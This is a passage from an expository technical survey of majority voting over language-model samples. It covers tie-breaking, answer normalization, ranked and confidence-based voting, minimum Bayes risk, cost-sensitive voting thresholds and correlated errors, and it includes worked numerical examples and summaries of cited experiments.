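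$$\binom{2m-1}{m}\,p^{m}q^{m-1}\times q \times \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The chance that a wrong lead is overturned is

$$\binom{2m-1}{m-1}\,p^{m-1}q^{m}\times p \times \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Adding a fourth vote to three doesn't change accuracy when a coin flip breaks ties, because the gains and losses cancel. If each voter is right 60% of the time, three votes and four votes both give the correct answer 64.8% of the time. With four votes, the correct answer wins outright 47.5% of the time. Another 34.6% of votes end in a tie, and the coin flip picks the correct answer in half of those.

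The tie-breaking rule greatly affects accuracy in this example. If the program counts every tie as a failure, voting with four samples is right only 47.5% of the time, less often than a single vote. If it breaks ties alphabetically on a yes-no question, every tie goes to "no", so the program is right 82.1% of the time when the correct answer is "no" and 47.5% when it is "yes".

### Tied votes and indifference

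A chooser who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between two options if their expected utilities are equal. Neither option is ahead in a tied vote either, but a tie and indifference respond differently to a small change.

Suppose a company is choosing between two suppliers, each with an expected utility of 100. If the first supplier offers a discount worth 1, its expected utility rises to 101, and a company that maximizes expected utility chooses it. Now suppose the company instead uses a majority vote over ten sampled model answers, which split 5–5. A discount announced after the sampling doesn't change the count, and a coin toss still picks the supplier without the discount half the time. A programmer could let the discount break the tie, but that would add a rule that isn't based on votes.

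The discount can affect the vote if it is in the prompt when the samples are drawn. If every sample had rated the suppliers as equal and picked one at random, all ten might now choose the first. If five samples had found the first supplier much better and five the second, a small discount might change none of their choices. Both situations can produce a 5–5 count, so you can't tell from the count alone whether the options are equally good or the samples disagree strongly. The tie may also be due to chance, since a model that chooses the first supplier 60% of the time splits 5–5 in about a fifth of ten-sample votes.

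### One answer in several wordings

Here is an invented count for a probability question whose correct answer is one half:

| Extracted text | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

Six of the ten samples gave the correct answer, but it was written in three ways, so a program that compares text exactly returns 0.25. More samples would not fix this, because the vote converges to the most probable text, which is "0.25" if the shares in the table match the model's probabilities. A new option that differs in more than wording can also split votes.

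The usual remedy is *normalization*, converting answers to a standard form before counting them. The evaluation tool lm-evaluation-harness has filters that extract the answer, convert it to lower case and strip whitespace, which users can apply before a majority vote. With these filters, "Paris" and "paris" count as the same answer, but "1/2" and "0.5" still count as different ones. To match those, a program has to compare their mathematical values. AReaL's script includes a function that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, with a limit of five seconds per comparison.

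Normalization can also merge answers that mean different things. A program that deletes units will count "5 cm" and "5 m" as one answer, which can change the winner as easily as splitting the vote can.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Normalization helps little with explanations, summaries or code, where two samples may agree in substance but share few sentences. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) compares several ways to find the most common meaning. One, *universal self-consistency*, puts all the responses into a new prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. Another, which needs less computation, measures how many words the responses share, weighting some words more than others.

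Oh and Lee's own method, *latent self-consistency*, turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It adds six special tokens to the end of each finished response, runs the model over them, and averages the model's internal representations of these tokens to get the embedding. Training changes only the special tokens' own representations, so that the embeddings of responses with the same answer move closer together and those of responses with different answers move apart.

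The program then measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair of embeddings and gives response $i$ the score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}.$$

The exponential gives close matches much more weight than distant ones, so a response scores well if it has many close matches. The program returns the response with the highest score. This response should come from the largest group of similar responses, even though the program never counts votes.

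Oh and Lee tested this with ten responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The response their method selected belonged to the largest group in 93% to 97% of cases on average, compared with 79% to 90% for universal self-consistency and 75% to 86% for a random pick. For long answers, GPT-4.1 decided which responses agreed, so which group was largest depended partly on a model's judgement.

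On questions with short answers, the method was about as accurate as an ordinary vote. It averaged 72.3% against 72.2% for the smaller Llama model, 76.8% against 77.1% for Qwen, and 82.6% against 82.7% for the larger Llama. One would expect this if exact matching already groups most short answers correctly. The benefit on long answers varied. On a set of short programming tasks, the smaller Llama model's score rose from 64.8% with a single response to 69.2%, while Qwen's rose from 81.0% to 81.2%. The method added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for universal self-consistency.

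### What a first-choice vote discards

Even with perfect grouping, each sample contributes only its preferred answer. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, show what this can hide with two sets of seven rankings, listed here from best to worst:

| | Three voters | Two voters | Two other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| Second set | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B |

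In both sets, A has three first choices and the other two answers have two each, so A wins the ordinary vote. But in the first set, four of the seven voters prefer B to A and five prefer B to C, so B wins every head-to-head comparison and is the *Condorcet winner*. In the second set, A beats both B and C by five votes to two. A rule that uses only first choices gives the same result for both sets.

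A Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other answer head to head, may not exist. Wang, Wang and Huang give an example with eight sampled rankings. Three rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6–2, B beats C by 5–3, and C beats A by 5–3. Counting only first choices doesn't produce a winner either, because A and C tie with three each.

Different ranked voting rules produce different winners here. *Instant-runoff voting* removes the answer with the fewest first choices, B, and passes its two votes to C, which wins 5–3. A *Borda count* awards three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Answer A wins with 17 points, ahead of C with 16 and B with 15. *Mean reciprocal rank* awards 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a point instead, and A wins again.

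### Experiments with ranked votes

Wang, Wang and Huang tested these three rules on ten models and six sets of questions, drawing eight responses per question. Worked examples in the prompt led the model to end each response with a ranking of the possible answers. On open-ended questions, the model first had to propose several candidates, usually four or five.

The table gives average accuracy over the six sets for four of the models. The last column shows the result for the best of the three ranked rules for each model, chosen after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the accuracy of ranked voting.

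| Model | Majority vote | Best ranked vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.9% | 87.4% |

The strongest model gained only half a point. Nearly all of LLaMA-3-8B's gain came from two of the six sets, algebra word problems and unscrambling words, while its accuracy on commonsense questions rose by less than a point. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes the gains from ranked voting as modest.

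Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, since asking for a ranking makes the model consider more alternatives before it answers. The researchers tested this with LLaMA-3-8B by taking the top answer from a single ranked response, and found no consistent gain. But on one set of factual questions, the ranked method beat majority voting even when each ranking contained only one answer. Such a ranking has no second choice to count, so that advantage must come from the prompt or from chance.

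Rankings also reduced ties. On commonsense questions, 5.1% of ordinary votes ended in a tie, compared with 4.4% under Borda and 2.3% under mean reciprocal rank. Instant-runoff voting also reduced ties on those questions but left the rate unchanged at 4.3% on the factual set.

### Head-to-head comparisons without rankings

Most samples contain no ranking, so Hua and colleagues use confidence instead. To compare answers A and B, their program pairs every sample that gave A with every sample that gave B. A's comparison score is the fraction of pairs in which the A sample is more confident, minus the fraction in which the B sample is. If there are more than two answers, the program averages A's scores against the others, giving more weight to comparisons with answers that have more votes. It then multiplies each answer's vote count by $e^{s}$, where $s$ is that answer's average score.

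Suppose A has six votes and B has two, but B's samples have higher confidence in every pair. B's score is 1 and A's is −1, so B wins with a total of $2e$, or about 5.4, against $6/e$, or about 2.2, for A.

Hua and colleagues tested this with 32 samples per question. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 81.5% with a plain vote to 86.7%, and on the 2025 AIME from 75.7% to 79.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each gain amounts to one or two problems. The average gain of about two points across 33 model-benchmark combinations is better evidence.

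Ordinary confidence weighting did little here, which is consistent with Althoubi's finding that it does not help, though the head-to-head result seems to conflict with that finding. With the same measure of confidence, ordinary weighting scored 81.7% and 76.0% on the two exams. It may do little because the samples' confidence scores are close together and barely change the totals, whereas a head-to-head comparison counts a small difference as a full win. A Borda-style vote, which weighted each sample by its rank in a different measure of confidence, scored between the two methods on both exams, at 83.7% and 76.7%.

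These comparisons do not recover the missing rankings. A sample with answer C may have higher or lower confidence than the others, but its confidence in C does not indicate whether A or B would have ranked second.

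## For which goals is the most frequent answer the best choice?

Returning the most frequent answer can be the best policy when an answer has no value unless it is exactly right. If a close answer also has some value, a different answer can be the better choice for the same samples, sometimes one that no sample contained.

### Exact-match utility

Exact-match utility is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that $y$ is the correct answer. The expected utility of returning $a$ is then

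$$EU(a) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbf{1}[a=y] = \pi(a),$$

because every term except $y=a$ is zero. An answer's expected utility equals its probability of being correct, so the best choice is the answer most likely to be correct. The particular values 1 and 0 make no difference. If a correct answer is worth $u$ and any wrong answer is worth some smaller amount $v$, the expected utility is $v+(u-v)\pi(a)$, which puts the answers in the same order.

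A vote share measures only how often the model gives an answer. The proof therefore supports majority voting only if vote shares rank the answers in the same order as well-founded probabilities of being correct, and if all errors are equally bad.

The ranking condition requires only that the answer most likely to be correct gets the most votes. The vote shares don't have to match the answers' chances of being correct. Suppose three answers have 90%, 7% and 3% of the votes, while their chances of being correct are 50%, 30% and 20%. The first answer's vote share far overstates its chance of being correct, but the vote still returns the best answer.

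A mathematics benchmark is designed to treat all errors as equally bad, so a close answer earns no marks. The size of the error does matter when estimating a delivery time, since being off by an hour is better than being off by a week.

Many programs return the most likely output whatever the task. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this implicitly optimizes exact match, even when the developer will judge the result by its distance from the true value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) similarly argues that a forecaster who must name a single number needs to know the scoring rule in advance, or at least which summary of the possible outcomes, such as the mean, to report.

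### Minimum Bayes risk

To choose by *minimum Bayes risk* is to pick the answer with the lowest expected loss, where the loss $L(y,a)$ is the cost of returning $a$ when $y$ is correct. A program can rarely sum over everything a language model might write, so it averages over samples $a_1,\dots,a_N$ instead:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(a_i,a).$$

Each sample takes a turn as the correct answer, and the program returns the candidate that does best on average.

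If the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, a candidate's average loss is the fraction of samples that gave some other answer, which is one minus its vote share. The candidate with the lowest average loss therefore wins the vote. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this argument in *It's MBR All the Way Down* to show that self-consistency is a special case of minimum Bayes risk.

This connection also helps explain why, in the 2022 experiments, voting worked better over random samples than over the outputs of beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability text. Bertsch and colleagues point out that the frequencies of random samples estimate the model's probabilities without bias, as the formula requires. They suggest that sampling with no adjustment to the probabilities might work better still, but the 2022 experiments did not test this.

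The formula treats the model's answer distribution as a belief about which answer is correct. Under exact match, that belief only has to rank the right answer first. Most other losses also depend on the sizes of the probabilities, so the overconfident shares of 90%, 7% and 3% would distort an average, even though they are harmless under exact match.

### Mode, median and mean

Suppose ten samples estimate a quantity. Four say 10, three say 20 and three say 30. If the vote shares are taken as probabilities, the possible answers compare as follows:

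| Answer returned | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9.0 | 150 |
| 19 | 0% | 7.2 | 69 |
| 20 | 30% | 7.0 | 70 |
| 30 | 30% | 11.0 | 190 |

Exact match favours 10, absolute error favours 20 and squared error favours 19. These are the mode, the median and the mean of the samples. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, state the general result for all three and prove it for squared error, where the expected loss of any answer $a$ splits into two parts:

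$$\mathbb{E}[(a-Y)^2] = (a-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. The variance, here 69, is the same whatever the program returns, so the best it can do is make the other term zero by returning the mean. For absolute error, moving the answer slightly upwards brings it closer to every sample above it and further from every sample below it. The move helps as long as more than half of the samples lie above, so the best answer is the median.

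In an example from Lukasik and colleagues, a model assigns a product review one star with probability 0.3, three stars with probability 0.3 and five stars with probability 0.4. The most probable rating is five, but three has the smallest expected absolute error.

They also tested the idea on three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, using 16 samples per item. On Amazon reviews, taking the median reduced the average error from 0.495 stars with a single greedy response to 0.474 for the smallest model, and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. Taking the mean also improved predictions of how similar two sentences are. These gains are small, shrink as the models grow, and don't come from a direct comparison with majority voting. Using the right summary also can't fix a poor answer distribution. *TRACT* (2025) notes that large numerical errors can remain after ordinary fine-tuning, and describes later work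 that builds the squared-error rule into training.

Gains are larger when language models judge other models' responses. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a judge score each of two responses from 1 to 9 and predicted that people would prefer the one with the higher score. They used either the judge's most probable score, which a vote over many samples would select, or the average score weighted by probability. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with human preferences, the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Across all their models, prompts and datasets, the average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

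Ties account for most of the improvement from averaging scores on RewardBench. The two responses had the same most probable score in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama, and each tie earned half a point. On those pairs, the averages identified the preferred response 72% and 69% of the time, which is enough to explain about nine-tenths of each gain. The experiment still measures whether an answer is right or wrong, but the question is which response is better, and taking the mode of each response's scores discards small differences before the two are compared.

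The advantage of averaging was smaller when the judge wrote an explanation before scoring, falling from 4.0 points to 2.3 for GPT-4o. After one chain of reasoning, the judge's probabilities cluster around a single score. Sampling several chains might restore some of the spread, but these experiments used only one greedy chain per judgement.

When yes-no verdicts are coded as 1 or 0, absolute error and exact match are the same loss, so the median of an odd number of verdicts is the majority verdict. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median of three model judges for this reason. Verdicts of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67, a value that no judge gave. *DLawBench* cites this as a drawback of the mean, but 0.67 also shows that one judge disagreed. Switching to the mean would have changed two of the benchmark's headline scores by about 0.04 on average.

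Averages are useful only if the values between two answers are also sensible answers. If 10, 20 and 30 were bus routes, returning 19 would make no sense. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes the same problem in text. In its example, a customer-service prompt asks for either repair steps or a warranty email, but not both. Some samples contain steps and others an email, and selecting by a standard measure of text similarity returns a response that mixes the two.

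To find out how common such compromises are, they built 3,000 sets of responses that varied in type, such as paragraphs, lists and tables. With two widely used similarity measures, the selected response was the best of its own type in only 36% and 48% of cases. They then changed the utility to score each response mainly on its similarity to others of its type. This raised the win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions.

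### Answers with several parts

A program that asks three yes-no questions at once can vote on the whole answer or on each part. Suppose a third of the samples are (yes, yes, no), a third are (yes, no, yes) and a third are (no, yes, yes). Each part is "yes" in two-thirds of the samples, so voting on each part returns (yes, yes, yes), which matches none of the samples.

If one of the three sampled answers is correct, this combination is certain to be wrong, but in exactly one part. Each sampled answer has a one-third chance of being completely right and is otherwise wrong in two parts, so it has 1.33 wrong parts on average. Part-by-part voting therefore minimizes the expected number of wrong parts (*Hamming loss*), while voting on whole answers minimizes the chance of any error (*subset 0–1 loss*).

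An examiner who marks each part separately should prefer the part-by-part vote. But if the parts are three repairs and the budget covers only two, the part-by-part result (yes, yes, yes) is unaffordable. This can happen even though every sample stayed within the budget, because each repair is voted on separately.

Voting on whole answers and voting on each part separately can disagree even when one whole answer is clearly the most common. Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020), in *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers*, give a case in which (0, 0, 0) has a probability of 1/4, while (1, 1, 1) and the three answers with exactly two ones have a probability of 3/16 each. As the number of samples grows, the whole-answer vote converges to (0, 0, 0), but the vote by part converges to (1, 1, 1) because each part is 1 with a probability of 9/16.

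Referendums have the same difficulty. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that when voters decide three propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. The paper includes a real case from California in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) tested this choice on language models, using questions with several correct answers. They drew 20 responses per question and converted each into a set of items. An item-by-item vote keeps every item that appears in at least half of the responses. The table gives the average number of items per question that each method wrongly included or left out.

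| Model | Self-consistency baseline | Vote on whole sets | Item-by-item vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.729 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.706 | 0.692 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.975 | 0.913 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.588 | 0.563 | 0.525 |

Item-by-item voting reduced errors by 6% to 15% compared with voting on whole sets. This is expected, because it minimizes the exact quantity reported in the table. Under F1, a score that balances wrong items against missing ones, the best set beat the whole-set vote by at most 0.017. On trivia questions with a single answer, where the goal is an exact match, the researchers' method reduces to a vote, and it scored within half a percentage point of the self-consistency baseline.

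The experiment on summaries is better evidence because it includes a measure that the method did not target. The program broke each sampled summary into statements about how people, places and things are related, and kept the statements that appeared in at least half of the samples. For all four models, the result scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher than self-consistency on AlignScore, which measures how faithful a summary is to its source.

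Item-by-item voting can also return an empty set. This happens if three samples answer "Which oceans border the USA?" with "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", because no ocean gets half the votes. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way to abstain. Hamming loss favours the empty set here because it counts a missing item as no worse than a false one, but it does not match the goal of a user who needs at least one ocean.

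### When more than half of the samples agree

Many of these disagreements disappear if the winner has more than half of the votes. Suppose answer $m$ has a probability $p$ above one half, and the loss is a distance $d$. A distance is symmetric, and going from one point to another through a third is never a shortcut. Compare $m$ with any other answer $a$. If $m$ is correct, returning $a$ adds a loss of $d(a,m)$. If some other answer is correct, returning $a$ instead of $m$ can save at most $d(a,m)$. On average, returning $a$ therefore increases the loss by at least

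$$p\,d(a,m) - (1-p)\,d(a,m) = (2p-1)\,d(a,m),$$

which is positive. So $m$ is the best choice under exact match, absolute error, Hamming loss and every other distance.

Squared error is not a distance in this sense. If six samples are 10 and four are 30, the mean, 18, minimises the average squared error, even though most samples are 10. Losses that depend on the direction of the error are not distances either, and under them the best choice can differ from the answer given by a large majority of samples.

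The choice of loss therefore tends to matter most when the samples are scattered. Experiments fit this pattern. Tomov and colleagues found the largest improvements where a model's answers varied most. Lukasik and colleagues found that improvements were smallest for larger models, in some cases because those models' predictions were more concentrated.

### Votes as evidence

Minimum Bayes risk starts from a set of probabilities. A different argument for voting starts from voters who each know something about the correct answer, and asks what their votes reveal. Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney (2026), in *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design*, study this for groups such as laboratories that each recommend one of several experiments. They prove that majority voting is the best rule under these conditions:

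- all errors are equally bad;
- every option is equally likely to be correct before the votes come in;
- the votes are independent once the correct option is fixed;
- every voter has the same probability $\alpha$ of choosing the correct option and the same smaller probability $\beta$ of choosing each wrong one.

The proof is short. If option $j$ is correct and $n_j$ of $M$ voters chose it, the probability of the observed votes is

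$$\alpha^{n_j}\beta^{M-n_j} = \beta^M\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{n_j}.$$

Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, this probability grows with $n_j$. All options were equally likely beforehand, so the one with the most votes is now the most likely to be correct.

Their counterexample changes only the voters' reliability. With three options, two weak voters are each right 36% of the time and choose each wrong option 32% of the time, while a strong voter is right 90% of the time and chooses each wrong option 5% of the time. Both weak voters choose option 1 and the strong voter chooses option 2. The probability of these votes is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.00648 if option 1 is correct, 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.09216 if option 2 is correct, and 0.00512 if option 3 is correct. Option 2 therefore has an 89% chance of being right, although it lost the vote 2–1. At least 25 weak voters would have to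 choose option 1 to outweigh the strong voter.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weights for independent voters of unequal reliability. With two options, a voter who is right with probability $x$ should have a weight proportional to $\log(x/(1-x))$, so one voter at 90% gets slightly more weight than five voters at 60% combined. If all voters are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule is majority voting. The paper concludes that this justifies using majority voting to choose among responses from a single model.

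Besides equal accuracy, the proof of that conclusion requires samples to be independent once the correct answer is fixed. Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, which is a much weaker condition because many questions of very different difficulty have the answer "yes".

In the earlier yes-no test, the model's success rates were 90% on one half and 30% on the other. If these rates hold whichever answer is correct, three samples split 2–1 with the majority right on 21.6% of the questions and with the majority wrong on 23.4%. After a split vote, the minority answer is therefore more likely to be correct, because a split suggests a question from the harder half, where the model is usually wrong. A program that followed unanimous votes but chose the minority answer after split ones would be right 61.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for majority voting. So even when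 every sample has the same average accuracy and gets equal weight, the majority answer isn't always the best choice.

Correlated errors do not always have this effect. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses yes-no votes in which the voters' errors share a common random component. If both answers are equally likely at the start and errors are symmetric, the majority answer is still the most probable one. The result differs from the test above because of the mix of questions. Majority voting remains optimal if questions that the model gets right 70% of the time are at least as common as questions that it gets right 30% of the time, and likewise for 90% and 10% and every other pair that adds up to 100%. The test above does not meet this condition because it has questions at 30% but none at 70%.

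Treating votes as evidence can also give very different probabilities from using vote shares as probabilities. Suppose 100 independent voters, each right 40% of the time and equally likely to choose either of two wrong options, split 40–30–30. Nagananda's formula gives the leader odds of $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 18 to 1, against each rival, and therefore a 90% chance of being correct. Minimum Bayes risk would use the shares directly and put this chance at 40%.

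When only an exact match counts, both methods choose the most frequent answer. They differ when the goal is a small squared error. If the options are the numbers 10, 20 and 30, with 10 in the lead, using the vote shares as probabilities gives 19, while treating the votes as independent evidence gives about 11.5. The second method's greater confidence in 10 can be justified when the votes come from separate observers, but not when they are a hundred samples from one model on one question, because those samples mostly measure the model's own answer distribution more precisely.

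### Is voting expected-utility maximization?

Eikema and colleagues present majority voting as a search for the most probable output and contrast it with minimum Bayes risk, which they trace to expected-utility maximization. Bertsch and colleagues class majority voting as a form of minimum Bayes risk. The two descriptions are compatible because, when the utility is exact match, the most probable output has the highest expected utility. Majority voting therefore approximately maximizes expected exact-match utility, with the model's answer distribution as the belief.

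Maximizing some utility is only a weak reason to use majority voting, because almost any rule does that. For example, a program that always returns the shortest response maximizes a utility that rewards only brevity. The reason is stronger when the utility matches the goals of the person who will use the answer. This is often the case for an exam question with an answer key, but often not for an estimate, a rating or a plan with several parts.

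Changing the rule requires little computation, since a program can take the median or a part-by-part vote of samples it already has. Choosing a utility is harder. Sosa and colleagues observe that experts often struggle to put numbers on their preferences, so most analysts use a standard loss. A program that optimizes a ready-made measure will reproduce that measure's biases. Bertsch and colleagues cite translation studies in which optimizing BLEU, a measure based on overlapping words, favoured shorter sentences, and optimizing COMET, a learned measure of quality, led to more mistakes in names and numbers.

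## What happens when one mistake costs more than another?

Majority voting ignores what a mistake would cost. Suppose a program asks a model 100 times whether a batch of medicine is clean, and 80 samples say that it is. Releasing a contaminated batch costs 100, holding back a clean one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the vote shares as probabilities gives these expected losses:

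| Action | Loss if clean (80%) | Loss if contaminated (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Hold | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Releasing the batch has five times the expected loss of holding it, but a program that follows the vote releases it. If the loss from releasing a contaminated batch rises to 1,000, the expected loss of releasing becomes 200, while that of holding stays at 4. The vote is still 80 to 20, so the program still releases it.

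This failure doesn't require shared errors. It would occur even if exactly 80% of such batches were clean, because the vote count doesn't measure how serious each mistake is.

### The cost cutoff

Let $p$ be the probability that the batch is clean, $L$ the loss from releasing a contaminated batch and $G$ the loss from holding a clean one. Releasing has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$ and holding has an expected loss of $pG$. Releasing is therefore better when

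$$(1-p)L < pG, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

With losses of 100 and 5, the cutoff is 100/105, or 95.2%. With losses of 1,000 and 5, it is 99.5%. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 20 and 1 also give 95.2%.

If the two losses are equal, the cutoff is 50%, the same as in a majority vote on a yes-no question. A company that always follows the majority answer therefore behaves as if both mistakes were equally bad. The cutoff can also be below 50%. If the medicine were the only treatment for a fatal disease and contamination caused at most a rash, the loss might be 100 for holding a clean batch and 5 for releasing a contaminated one. The company should then release any batch with more than a 4.8% chance of being clean.

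### How many votes to require

A *threshold rule* selects an action only if at least $k$ of $n$ votes favour it. If vote shares are treated as probabilities, a cutoff of 95.2% means releasing the batch only when at least 96 of 100 sampled answers are "clean". A cutoff of 99.5% requires all 100. With ten samples, both cutoffs require a unanimous vote.

The strictest threshold this method can set is unanimity. Even if releasing a contaminated batch would cost a billion, the method would treat 100 votes out of 100 as certainty, and the program would release the batch. A better way to set $k$ is to use evidence about how often good and bad batches receive each number of votes.

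Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a general method. They score a rule by the rate at which it rejects good cases plus $\kappa$ times the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In the notation of the batch example,

$$\kappa = \frac{\pi_B L}{\pi_G G},$$

where $\pi_B$ and $\pi_G$ are the proportions of bad and good cases. Raising the threshold from $k$ to $k+1$ changes the decision only when exactly $k$ voters approve, so the stricter rule is better if

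$$P(k \text{ approvals} \mid \text{good}) < \kappa\, P(k \text{ approvals} \mid \text{bad}).$$

The required number of approvals should rise when wrongful approval becomes more serious or bad cases become more common, and fall when wrongful rejection becomes more serious. Li and Hai prove that the best $k$ never falls as $\kappa$ rises, whatever the correlation between the votes.

Suppose 10% of batches are contaminated, and five independent tests each approve 80% of clean batches and 20% of contaminated ones. Holding a clean batch still costs 5.

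| Cost of releasing a contaminated batch | $\kappa$ | Cutoff | Approvals required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 95.2% | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 99.5% | 4 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 222 | 99.95% | 5 of 5 |

A simple majority is the right rule in the first row, even though three votes out of five is only 60%. Clean batches are nine times as common as contaminated ones, and a 3–2 vote to approve multiplies those odds by four, to 36 to 1, which is a 97.3% probability that the batch is clean. At a cost of 100,000, even five approvals would not justify a release.

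The threshold also has to change with the number of votes. A program that requires 96 approvals is strict with 100 samples and very lenient with 1,000.

### Twenty-eight models as screeners

To see how much the threshold matters in practice, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. Twenty had downloadable weights, and the other eight included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to approve or reject items in four tasks:

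- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it;
- 400 solutions to maths problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error;
- 357 short programs, 157 of which the researchers had altered so that they failed a test;
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three times at temperature 0.7. The researchers then estimated how strongly the errors were correlated. In their statistical model, every vote depends on a hidden score with one part shared by all voters and one part specific to each voter. The correlation $\rho$ is the fraction of the score's total variance that comes from the shared part.

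For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority vote over three such samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Among models with downloadable weights, those from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

The correlation may be near-perfect partly because the models had to answer in one word. When five models reasoned before judging factual claims, the estimated correlation for repeated samples fell from 1.00 to 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.98. That interval is wide, but 0.80 is still far above the 0.38 that Li and Hai estimated between different models that reasoned about the same task.

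Correlation puts a floor under the error rate of a majority vote. In the statistical model, a voter is right when

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon \le \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $W$ is the shared part, $\varepsilon$ is the voter's own part, $p$ is the chance that one voter is right and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With endless voters, half of the individual parts lie below zero, so the majority is right exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,W \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$. If $p$ is above one half, the error rate therefore approaches

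$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

If voters are right 80% of the time, adding more votes cannot bring the error rate below 13.9% when the correlation is 0.6, or below 17.3% when it is 0.8. Even unlimited votes would remove less than a third of the original 20% error rate in the first case and about an eighth in the second. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but it cannot eliminate both.

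Li and Hai used the odd-numbered items to estimate error rates and correlations and to choose thresholds, then measured the loss on the even-numbered items. The committees had three to nine members, and $\kappa$ ranged from 1/4 to 4.

| Threshold | Average loss, multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Based on costs and error rates, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Based on costs, error rates and correlations | 50.77 |

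The total reduction was 15.7%, and about four-fifths of it came from choosing a threshold without modelling correlation. Some of that gain may not come from treating one mistake as worse than another, because the procedure also corrected for models that approved too often or too rarely.

But these averages mostly describe committees of different models. For committees of three samples from one model, the better thresholds reduced the loss by only 2.0%, compared with 19.9% for the other committees. If three samples almost always agree, requiring one, two or three approvals leads to almost the same decisions.

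A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a near-unanimous one. In one of Li and Hai's calculations, nine voters each approve 75% of good cases and 25% of bad ones, and their errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases. Nine approvals are then weaker evidence that a case is good than eight are, because voters who wrongly approve a bad case tend to do so together.

### Putting the costs in the prompt

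The best defense of voting is that the samples were given the wrong question. The program could instead state the costs in the prompt and have the samples vote on the action, as in the food company example. The vote can then change with the costs. Suppose every sample estimates an 80% chance that the batch is clean. All 100 should vote "hold" when releasing a contaminated batch costs 100. If that cost fell to 1, the cutoff for release would be a 16.7% chance that the batch is clean, and all 100 should vote "release".

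Majority voting can still go wrong when the samples disagree about the facts. Suppose 60 samples put the chance that the batch is clean at 97%, and 40 put it at 50%. With the original costs, the 60 favor releasing the batch, correctly given their own estimates, and win the vote. But the average estimate across all 100 samples is 78.2%, and at that probability releasing the batch has an expected loss of 21.8, compared with 3.9 for holding it.

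Releasing is better by only 1.85 according to the estimates of the 60, while holding is better by 47.5 according to those of the 40. The vote doesn't take these margins into account, so its result would be the same if the 40 had all estimated a 100% chance that the batch was contaminated. Averaging the estimates does account for the size of the disagreement, though it can still be wrong because some samples may have reasoned better than others.

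Stating the costs also does not correct a mistaken estimate that all the samples share, and it helps only if models change their choices when the costs change.

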